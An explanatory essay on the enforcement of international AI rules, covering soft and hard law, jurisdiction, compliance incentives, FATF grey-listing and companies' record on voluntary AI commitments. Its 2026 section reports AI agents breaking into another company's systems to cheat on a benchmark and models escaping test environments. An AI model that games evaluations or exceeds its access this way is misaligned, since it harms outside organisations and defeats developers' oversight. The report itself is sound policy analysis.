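# Soft law, hard law and the enforcement of international rules on advanced AI

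## The difference between a binding rule and an enforced one

Lawyers usually sort international rules on artificial intelligence first by whether they create a legal obligation. Soft law, such as declarations, principles, codes and voluntary commitments, guides conduct without creating one. Hard law does create a legal obligation, most often through a treaty or a statute. Most of what governments and companies have agreed across borders about AI is soft law, and so is most of what they have agreed about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

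Hard law does not always come with a court or a penalty. A treaty can fully bind a state without giving anyone the power to rule that the state has broken it. Court-enforced law is the narrower category of hard law that a court can apply to a party against its will, with consequences if the party ignores the judgment. Speed limits are an example. The 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is hard law but is not court-enforced. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes it as binding and quite precise, but with almost no legal authority given to a third party.

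There is a lot of soft law on AI. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* lists, among other examples, the principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024; the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture; and a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Researchers at Arizona State University found 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 or later, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism.

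A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. States often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no binding obligation, as they did at Rio in 1992, but the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* also gives the example of the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China, which is a treaty. A document is binding if the parties meant it to create legal rights and duties. Sometimes they make their intent explicit. The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that it was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty.

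### Binding force and consequences

Whether a rule is binding and whether anything happens to those who break it are separate questions. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, point out that soft law can be enforced by non-legal means. They count as soft law both an insurer's conditions for coverage and a requirement that researchers meet ethical standards before they can publish. A developer that breaks an insurer's conditions can lose its coverage without any court ruling.

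Crossing the two questions gives four cells.

| | Little or no consequence for a breach | Real consequences for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Not legally binding** | A summit declaration, such as the one governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 | The standards of the Financial Action Task Force |
| **Legally binding** | The Council of Europe's AI convention | The EU AI Act |

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, cannot make laws, but it publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention binds the states that join it but has no court of its own. The EU AI Act is a regulation that authorities can enforce with fines.

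The table's columns are a rougher division than its rows. A state that breaks a treaty may lose other states' trust even if no institution reacts, so "little or no consequence" rarely means none at all. Still, "make it binding" is an incomplete proposal, because it moves a rule down a row but may not change the consequences of breaking it.

### Hardness as a matter of degree

Legal character also varies within each row. Abbott and colleagues measure it along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds its parties, so that others may judge their conduct by the general rules of international law. Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much power the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret, monitor or enforce a rule.

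Negotiators can decide independently how binding an agreement is, how precise it is and how much authority it delegates. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and precise but delegated little. The 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague, with weak institutions, and two years later its parties added the much more precise Montreal Protocol. The Helsinki Final Act was fairly precise but not binding.

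Legal obligations vary in strength. The UN climate convention requires its parties to act on emissions, but only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". A state can therefore lawfully leave such a treaty when the treaty matters most to everyone else.

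Precision and delegation can partly substitute for each other. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a vague phrase that courts have spent more than a century defining. Most treaties have no such courts, so the states bound by a vague clause usually interpret it themselves, and can be expected to do so in their own favour. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament, but it is hard to establish that any given government has failed to do so. A duty to develop AI "responsibly" would likewise probably achieve little without a body to interpret it, whereas a numerical limit on computing would leave less room for dispute.

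Delegation ranges from pure political bargaining, through mediation and non-binding arbitration, to binding arbitration and finally courts that private parties can approach directly. Even near the top of this scale, the third party may be unable to enforce its own decisions. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) explain in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that when a state loses a case at the World Trade Organization and does not comply, the panel authorises the winner to withdraw trade concessions of equal value. The winning state must therefore enforce the ruling itself, which is easier for a large economy than for a small one.

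The term "hard law" is used in two senses, which causes some confusion. Shaffer and Pollack follow Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five scholars behind the three dimensions, in using it for rules that are binding and precise and that come with delegation. They call an arrangement soft law if it is weaker on any of the three, so the test-ban treaty is soft in one respect. Many lawyers would find that odd, since for them an instrument either binds or it doesn't. Shaffer and Pollack trace the disagreement to the moment each camp has in mind. A judge settling a dispute has to decide whether a rule binds, while negotiators can choose from a range of designs. The judge's sense is more convenient for questions about what a court could enforce, because "hard law" then means only that the obligation exists, and one can ask about precision and delegation separately.

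A binding obligation has legal consequences even if no court can enforce it. A state injured by a breach may demand reparation under international law and take proportionate measures of its own in response. The state in breach must justify its conduct by what the text means, not just by its interests. Under a non-binding instrument, the injured state has only political remedies. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether this difference changes much in practice without strong delegation. They note only that states word their agreements so carefully that they must believe it does.

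### Which states a treaty binds, and from when

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A state normally signs a treaty first and consents to be bound by it later, through ratification. Unless the negotiating states agreed that signature would be binding, signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join. In many countries the legislature must approve a treaty before ratification, which can take years. States that did not sign in time can usually join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

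The treaty must also enter into force. Its text normally sets the condition for this, typically a minimum number of ratifications. If the states have not agreed on a condition, the treaty enters into force only when every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. After that, each party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so.

None of this applies to a state that does not join the treaty. Article 34 of the United Nations convention rules out obligations for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any such obligation expressly and in writing. A treaty rule can still come to bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. But custom requires widespread practice and is unlikely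 to produce an exact limit on computing, especially if the states with the largest data centres keep objecting.

A developer can sign a voluntary code, but it cannot ratify a treaty between states, so a treaty usually applies to it only through the state that hosts it. That state promises other states that certain things will not happen on its territory, and then passes a statute, issues licences, sends inspectors or prosecutes. If it never passes the statute, the state is in breach of the treaty, but the developer may have broken no law that any court could apply to it. A company may also have its headquarters in one country and rent its computing in another, which complicates the question of which state hosts it. International law sometimes applies to individuals directly (the UN tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia convicted officials of genocide and other crimes), but this remains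 unusual in commercial regulation.

### Power to legislate, to judge and to compel

"Jurisdiction" covers three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for someone, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to judge them, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel them, for instance by arresting them or seizing their property. A body can have one of these powers without the others, though people often assume it has all three.

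The judgment in the *Lotus* case of 1927 distinguished a state's power to make its law binding from its power to enforce it. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after his ship put in at Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, found that Turkey had broken no rule of international law by applying its criminal law to what had happened at sea. The court was much stricter about enforcement, holding that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Turkey could try the officer because he was in Turkey. If he had sailed straight home to France, Turkish law could still have covered his conduct, but Turkish police could not have arrested him there.

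A government can write a statute that covers foreign AI developers, and its courts may hear a case and give judgment. But it can collect a fine or halt a training run only if the developer has something within the government's reach, such as an office, a bank account or access to its market, or if the host state agrees to help. International courts are weaker in one respect, because they command no police anywhere.

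### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches a rule, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in conduct that the rule causes. Shaffer and Pollack take this distinction from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala. It is a reason not to judge a treaty by counting the parties that comply with it.

A footnote in *The Concept of Legalization* gives an example. Suppose drivers on a road normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 will have perfect compliance and no effect. A "drive slowly" sign is far less precise, but it will slow traffic if drivers take it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed.

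The same arithmetic applies to a limit on computing. Imagine ten developers, eight of whom plan training runs above a certain size. If a treaty sets its limit far above all their plans, all ten comply and nothing changes. If it sets the limit at that size and three developers exceed it, compliance is only 70%, but five developers have changed their plans because of the rule. The first treaty would look better on compliance figures alone, even though it had no effect. Compliance can be observed, at least with good inspection, but judging effectiveness requires a guess about what developers would otherwise have done. This is also why Abbott and colleagues leave obedience out of their definition of legalization. If they had included it, they could not have asked whether more law produces more obedience.

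### The example treaty

Suppose that a group of states, including State A and State B, has ratified a treaty, now in force, that forbids any training run above a set amount of computing unless international inspectors have access to it. (A training run is the process of fitting a model to data, and for the largest models it can occupy a big data centre for months.) A developer in State A carries out a run above the limit and lets no inspector in, and State B complains. The rule is hard law, and its computing limit is precise. It binds State A, but it applies to the developer only through whatever statute State A has passed. State B may claim that State A is in breach, but it has no right to send its own officers into the data centre. These facts leave open who would establish that the run took place, whether any court could hear the complaint, and what would happen to State A or the developer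 if they carried on.

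## Why states and companies keep rules that no court enforces

Even if no court can hear State B's complaint, State A may have good reasons to stop its developer. If it doesn't, other governments might trust it less, abandon their own restraint or retaliate. These reasons apply whether or not a rule is binding, so they can support soft law as well as a treaty without a court. Most of the evidence comes from fields other than AI. Economists have measured these effects most closely in the fight against money laundering.

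### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued in *How International Law Works* (2008) that even selfish states with no particular respect for international law would often comply with it. Thompson's review of the book describes three incentives behind this theory. States fear that if they break a rule, other states will stop cooperating (reciprocity) or punish them (retaliation). They also need to look trustworthy to find future partners (reputation).

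Reciprocity works best between two parties. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Either side could have halted its withdrawals if the other had not followed, and the threat was believable because it would have cost little to carry out. (Both governments also had their own reasons to want the weapons gone, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint reciprocity explains.)

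Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) points out that Guzman himself regards reciprocity and retaliation as weak tools in multilateral treaties. In the example treaty, if State B responded to State A's breach by letting its own developers exceed the limit, it would increase the danger for every other party, including those that had done nothing wrong. If it restricted trade with State A instead, it would bear the cost alone while all the others shared the benefit, so each state would prefer that another did it.

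*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2008) explains that a reputation for compliance is valuable because it allows states to make credible commitments to one another. After a breach, each future partner can protect itself by asking for more safeguards or refusing a deal. Each does so in its own interest, so nobody needs to organise the response.

Reputation gives states only a limited reason to keep rules. A state can have a good name in trade and a bad one in arms control. Others must also be able to see that it broke a rule before its reputation suffers, which is difficult if the rule is only to develop AI "responsibly". And a country with a large enough market will find partners whatever it has done. The same limits apply to companies, whose reputations depend on customers, staff and investors. A firm that sells to the public probably has more to lose than one that supplies a few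 government agencies.

### Peer review and the spread of norms

Peer review makes breaches easier to see. In the OECD's version, officials from other member governments examine a country's policies with help from the organisation's staff, the country answers their questions in committee, and the OECD publishes a report. Its working group on bribery does this for the parties to a 1997 anti-bribery convention, which is binding but has no court. In 2008 the group publicly criticised the United Kingdom's old bribery laws, and Parliament replaced them with the Bribery Act 2010. The government was also under pressure at home for dropping an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia, so the review was probably only part of the cause. A review carries no penalty, but it obliges officials to explain themselves to colleagues they will meet again, and it gives domestic critics a document that the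 government cannot easily dismiss.

Governments may also comply because they have come to regard a rule as normal. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization, and argue that different motives drive each stage. Campaigners first persuade some states, which adopt the norm for domestic reasons. Once enough have done so, the norm reaches a "tipping point", and other states follow under international pressure even if no domestic coalition is asking for it. By the last stage, hardly anyone argues about the norm. Women's suffrage followed roughly this course. New Zealand's parliament granted it in 1893 after a long domestic campaign, whereas most states that became independent after 1945 granted it from the start.

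Explaining compliance by states' belief in a norm can become circular. If the only sign that states believe in a norm is that they follow it, the belief does not explain why they follow it. Norms also spread slowly. Women's suffrage, for example, took most of a century. A norm against very large training runs would have to take hold among the few states that can host them, and those states would give up the most by accepting it.

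### Exclusion, and the move from norm to law

A group can make compliance a condition of something people want, such as insurance or publication. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives the example of the top stem cell research journals. They can credibly threaten to reject research that does not comply because they have plenty of other papers to publish. *Soft law 2.0*, an article from the same university's research programme, adds that grant funding can also be withheld. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer works partly this way between states, since its parties may not trade the chemicals it controls with countries that have not joined.

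Soft norms can also become enforceable duties. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that companies need not follow a technical standard unless domestic or international law incorporates it. Courts may also give soft norms legal force without a new statute. Marchant writes that once an industry has settled on a set of principles, a court can hold a company liable for harm that results from ignoring them.

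Contracts and public purchasing can also make voluntary standards binding. Card companies require shops by contract to follow the payment industry's private data security standard, and Nevada made compliance a legal duty in 2009. Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers on some contracts to hold a basic cybersecurity certificate. This requirement is binding on those suppliers, although only one country's courts can enforce it.

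### When a breach pays

All these pressures fit into one condition. A party that weighs costs against benefits will comply when

G ≤ p × S

where G is its gain from a breach, p is the chance that others detect the breach, and S is its total loss if they do. S covers everything described so far, from lost partners and markets to retaliation and the end of other parties' restraint.

Suppose a breach is worth 100. If the chance of detection, p, is 0.5, the loss from being caught, S, must reach 200 to deter it. At 0.9 a loss of about 111 is enough, and at 0.1 it takes 1,000. Good inspection raises p, so a milder penalty can work, but S would have to be at least 100 even if detection were certain.

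Other states may not respond to a breach even when they detect it. If they respond to only half the breaches they detect, a party will count only half of the threatened loss. With p at 0.5, the loss when they do respond would then have to be 400. Each state's reluctance to be the first to punish State A therefore weakens deterrence as much as poor inspection would.

The condition is a simplification. Some states break rules because they lack the staff to carry them out, and some companies follow rules because their engineers agree with them. The condition also depends on the party's own estimates, which may be wrong.

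Better detection cannot always deter a breach. If the heaviest loss other states could impose is 150 on the same scale, they can deter a breach worth 100 by detecting at least two in three, but no amount of inspection will deter a breach worth 200. Advanced AI could present this problem if whoever builds it first gains a military or economic lead that rivals can never undo, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). A government need not be sure of gaining that lead to be tempted, since a 5% chance of something worth 10,000 is worth 500. The lead would also reduce the penalty, because a state that had secured it could ignore trade sanctions. And a government that expects its rivals to cheat will add the loss from being left behind to G.

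But a government that thinks a forbidden training run might end in a disaster on its own territory will put a much lower value on G, possibly a negative one. The same beliefs about how powerful AI could become may therefore push a government toward breaking the rule or keeping it, depending on whether it expects to stay in control of what it builds.

Several kinds of evidence would help to show whether AI is such a case:

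- **How long leads last.** If rivals match each frontier model within months, by their own work or by theft, a breach buys little. If the leader's margin keeps growing because its systems speed up research on their successors, it could buy a great deal.
- **What a lead can do.** The important test is whether a better model gives its owner an advantage, for example in cyberattack or weapons design, that others cannot defend against. Benchmark scores are weak evidence on this point.
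- **What the leader still needs from others.** A state that depends on foreign chips, equipment or customers remains exposed to a large S, at least until it can replace them.
- **How governments behave.** One that freely sells its best chips and models to rivals presumably does not believe that it is giving away a decisive advantage.

The last item matters even if the government is mistaken, since it will decide whether to comply on the basis of what it believes.

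### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The rules against money laundering are a test of peer pressure in a field where a breach promises no such prize. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). Its forty non-binding recommendations call on governments to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, among other things. States put the recommendations into effect through their own laws, so a bank that fails to check a customer breaks domestic law.

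FATF members were slow to accept enforcement. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, report that in the early years members could not agree on a "white list" of countries with strong systems and relied on reviewing one another instead. They later devised a process of warnings and possible expulsion to deal with two members, Austria and Turkey. In 2000 they began listing uncooperative jurisdictions and named more than 20 within about two years. They added none after 2002 and then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly criticised it. The present system of lists dates from 2010.

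It begins with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other governments and institutions assess a country's laws, visit the country and write a report for FATF's members to discuss. The round that started in late 2025 will last nearly six years and puts more weight on whether a country's system works in practice. Powerful members are evaluated too. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reported that the October 2026 meeting had adopted evaluations of Mexico and the United States, for publication in December.

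A country with serious weaknesses may go on the grey list. Jurisdictions on this list have committed to fix those weaknesses within an agreed time and accept extra monitoring meanwhile, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The list had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026. Four left on 30 October after completing their action plans and none joined, leaving 18. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) lists Iran, North Korea and Myanmar as the countries on the blacklist, which is for more serious cases. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. For Myanmar, it asks for closer checks on transactions and warns that countermeasures could follow if the country has not made more progress by February 2027.

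Grey-listing places no obligation on banks. The National Law Review explains that FATF expressly says it is not making a general demand for closer checks, and that American banks' duties come from American law. Regulators nevertheless pass the list on. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encouraged the Commission's licensees to consider the list in their risk assessments, while acknowledging that FATF had not called for enhanced checks. A bank with little business in a listed country may then find it cheaper to close accounts there than to examine each one.

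### What a listing costs

Estimates of the damage from grey-listing vary a lot. The largest recent one comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP around a listing, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6% to 10.5%. The paper uses data for 2000 to 2017 on 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that put investors off, which makes the effect of listing hard to isolate. Kida and Paetzold therefore started with 2,842 possible control variables and used lasso, a technique that discards variables that add little to a prediction, first to select those that predict capital inflows and then to select those that predict grey-listing. They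 included both sets in an ordinary regression.

That figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Grey-listing observations made up only about 0.7% of the data. The estimate also depends on how much time around the announcement is counted as part of the event. It is 4.8% with one quarter on either side and 8.2% with four. Money had started leaving the country some quarters before the announcement, so some investors may have been reacting to the country's troubles rather than to the list.

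Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt that listing drives investors away. They re-examined a 2019 study by the political scientist Julia Morse, who had found that listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities (mainly deposits and debt securities). Morse had collected data on 47 listed countries, but her model dropped every observation with a missing control variable, which left only 10 of those countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the controls, they still found the effect among the 10, but it disappeared when they ran the same comparison on all 47. They also found no effect on portfolio investment.

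This is a serious objection to Morse's result, but it does not show that listing is harmless. Case-Ruchala and Nance caution that their comparison, which has no controls, can only show a correlation. Unrelated growth in some countries could also hide losses in others, and the test covers only 2010 to 2015.

In a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of publishing the list from the adjustments that banks make while an evaluation is still under way. One of their methods selects controls by machine learning, and the other looks for a sudden change in flows at the publication date. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, with a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the publication date. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they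 have ended. Emerging and developing countries and those more open to trade and foreign capital suffered most of the loss.

The safer estimate is probably that the listing itself costs a country one or two per cent of a quarter's GDP. That is still enough to worry a finance minister, and the compliance condition depends on the loss the minister fears. Case-Ruchala and Nance report that most FATF insiders consider the lists necessary, and suggest that people may be relying on beliefs formed in earlier years. Even exaggerated fear can get a statute passed, at least until governments learn that the loss is smaller than they thought.

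None of these studies measured whether listing reduces money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say that theirs did not. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said at the October 2026 meeting that assessors had rated effectiveness as low for 84% of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries. Many states seem to have adopted the rules without being able to make them work.

### Whether AI has the same features

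Under FATF, governments largely avoid having to give up trade or organise sanctions to punish a country, because banks withdraw from listed countries to reduce their own risk. The nearest equivalents to banks in AI are chip makers, cloud providers and insurers. But a cloud company would lose revenue by turning away customers from a country with poor AI oversight, and it would have little reason to do so unless its own government made serving them risky. Banks have such a reason because they face penalties at home for handling criminal money, so FATF's soft law relies on hard law in the countries where the big banks operate.

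It also relies on the listed country needing those banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance describe the listed countries, apart from Iran and North Korea, as a changing group of developing countries and jurisdictions. An alliance with the United States doesn't keep a country off the grey list. At least eighteen official US allies have appeared on it, according to Lawfare's discussion of a later book by Morse. Economic size may offer more protection. The companies that train the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China, which could absorb a loss of foreign business far more easily than a small open economy. A smaller country that hosts data centres full of imported chips is much more like the typical grey-listed state.

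FATF's evaluators can read a country's statutes, interview its regulators and count its prosecutions. An evaluator of AI rules could check in the same way whether a state has a licensing law, but would find it harder to confirm that no developer had secretly exceeded a computing limit.

The biggest difference is in G, the gain from breaking the rules. A country with lax banking rules gains modestly, by attracting some extra business and saving on administration. A state that broke a limit on frontier AI might hope to gain far more. A list of states with poor AI oversight could plausibly persuade many governments to pass laws and set up regulators, but it would be much less likely to restrain the leading AI powers, whose compliance matters most.

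### The case for soft law and its limits

Defenders of soft law usually begin by arguing that legislation is too slow. Marchant's "pacing problem" is that a technology affects society faster than governments can legislate for it. He recalls that people discussing nanotechnology some 15 years earlier insisted that only hard law would be enough, yet the United States still had no statute specific to nanotechnology when he wrote in 2021. He also argues in his Carnegie Council essay that soft law leaves more room for trial and error, because people can drop a measure that fails.

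Soft law is also easy to start. According to *Soft law 2.0*, any organisation can create or amend a programme, and the programme can apply across borders where a statute could not. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who compiled Arizona State's database of AI programmes, found that governments had initiated about a third of them. Companies, non-profit groups, standards bodies and alliances among them account for much of the rest. Treaties don't give companies this role, and important states may decline to join. Johnson and Bowman point out that Canada, the United States and Australia never ratified the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms.

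Johnson and Bowman prefer bodies in which governments and companies work together. They cite the council that drug regulators and industry associations from Japan, the United States and Europe founded in 1990 to align their testing standards. They admit that soft law is not always open to everyone. Some standards bodies charge fees to take part, and poorer countries are largely absent from the organisations that have written AI principles.

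The main reply is that soft law works least well where those who comply lose the most. Drug companies save money when regulators in different countries accept the same tests, so hardly anyone gains by abandoning the shared tests. Marchant concedes much of this. He writes that guidelines work better when every company has a reason to follow them, such as wanting its products to work with those of other companies. He thinks AI companies are less likely to accept guidelines that hurt their profits, such as a rule against deploying ways to manipulate people. A limit on the size of training runs would probably be even harder to get them to accept, because a developer that followed it might fall behind those that did not.

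Several of the defenders' examples also depend on hard law. Video game publishers created their rating system to keep the government from interfering. Marchant expects carmakers to follow guidelines on autonomous vehicles because they want to avoid formal regulation. Insurers insist on good practice because courts can order the companies they insure to pay damages. These cases support using soft law before or alongside legislation, which is mostly how its defenders present it. They offer much less support for relying on soft law alone, because a company that expects no statute has little reason to follow an expensive guideline.

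## What voluntary AI commitments have achieved

Governments and companies use soft law on AI to agree on shared terms and expectations, which requires little of them and often saves them trouble. They also use it to promise restraint that could lose them money or a technical lead. Soft law has worked fairly well for the first purpose. On the second, companies have mostly kept the easy promises and have weakened or narrowed several of the harder ones, although some of what they did in 2026 went further than a sceptic would have expected.

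### A definition that became law

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best example of successful norm-setting, because legislators have copied it even though it has no legal force of its own. OECD governments agreed on it with their AI principles in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. It covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect its surroundings.

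The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI through a list of techniques, which many critics found too broad. The final 2024 text drops the list and closely follows the OECD's definition. According to its preamble, the legislators wanted to align the definition with the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention contains almost the same definition, and California's legislature used a close variant in SB 53, its 2025 statute on frontier developers.

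The borrowed wording is unusually good evidence that a soft norm had an effect, because readers can trace it from text to text. Borrowing the definition was also easy, since no government gains much from having its own and companies that sell in several markets prefer a single one. A common definition helps negotiators agree on which systems a rule covers, but it doesn't restrict what anyone can build.

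### UNESCO and the new UN bodies

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics which says, among other things, that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. But UNESCO cannot penalise a member that ignores a recommendation, so a government could adopt this one and still continue a large surveillance programme. UNESCO mainly relies on "readiness assessments", in which a government reviews its own laws, institutions and skills with UNESCO's help. Dozens of governments have started one. The assessments are a practical way for a country with no AI policy to begin, but the number of them is a poor measure of how much conduct has changed.

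The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who do not represent their governments. They write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, but their mandate does not let them prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting, first held in Geneva in July 2026, where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's work and their own policies. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a developer or bind a state.

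It is too early to tell what they will achieve. The nearest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. Its first report, in 1990, gave negotiators an agreed account of the science, which helped them complete the UN climate convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising for decades afterwards. The AI panel could similarly help governments agree on how dangerous very large training runs are, which they would probably have to do before limiting them.

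### How companies scored against their promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on what the models can do, and protect model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model.

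Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. They awarded a point only if they found evidence in a company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on each indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

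Companies scored well where a promise cost them little. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. The average for watermarking and tracing content was 92%, but many companies earned those points only because they make no audio or image models. On the other hand, only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and 11 of the 16 companies got no points for protecting their weights. (The paper gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.)

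A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their model weights. The scores also measure compliance, not effectiveness. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which would mean that some of the highest scores went to the companies that had to change least.

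Companies promised more at the Seoul summit in 2024. Twenty of them agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would stay within them, and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Publishing a framework was about the easiest of these commitments to meet, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by late 2025.

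The frameworks that did appear were vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more by adopting commitments their peers had already made.

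Wang's team compared conduct with what the companies had promised, while Stelling's team compared written policies with the practices of much older industries, so the median of 18% does not mean that companies kept their Seoul promises worse than their White House ones. Stelling's team also acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a young field. More worryingly, it found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development. None scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept, and several measured their risk relative to that of competitors. Even an inspector with full access would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise worded so loosely.

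In October 2023, the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for advanced AI developers under the Hiroshima process. In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, which uses a common questionnaire to ask organisations how they apply it. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Common questions make the companies easier to compare, but answering is voluntary and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. The framework therefore has some features of peer review but lacks critical questioning by informed peers.

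### Pledges and pauses in 2026

These assessments all date from 2025, and the White House study uses even older data. In 2026, fiercer competition and a series of accidents tested the same promises.

One early commitment to be weakened was Anthropic's promise to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased this policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's framework had scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison two months earlier. The change makes sense for a developer that expects its own restraint to give a less careful rival the lead. But if every developer adds the same condition, a pause becomes possible only for one that is far enough ahead. Stelling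 and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training later in the year. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's models had also got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI said in August it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI halted more training in September after further incidents.

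Self-interest probably explains these pauses better than any pledge does. A developer that cannot keep its agents out of other people's computers risks lawsuits, lost customers and an investigation, whatever its policy says. The pauses do show that leading companies will stop some work without a court order, even while competing with each other. They are weaker evidence that companies would pause over dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, or pause long enough for rivals to catch up.

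### The embedded evaluators

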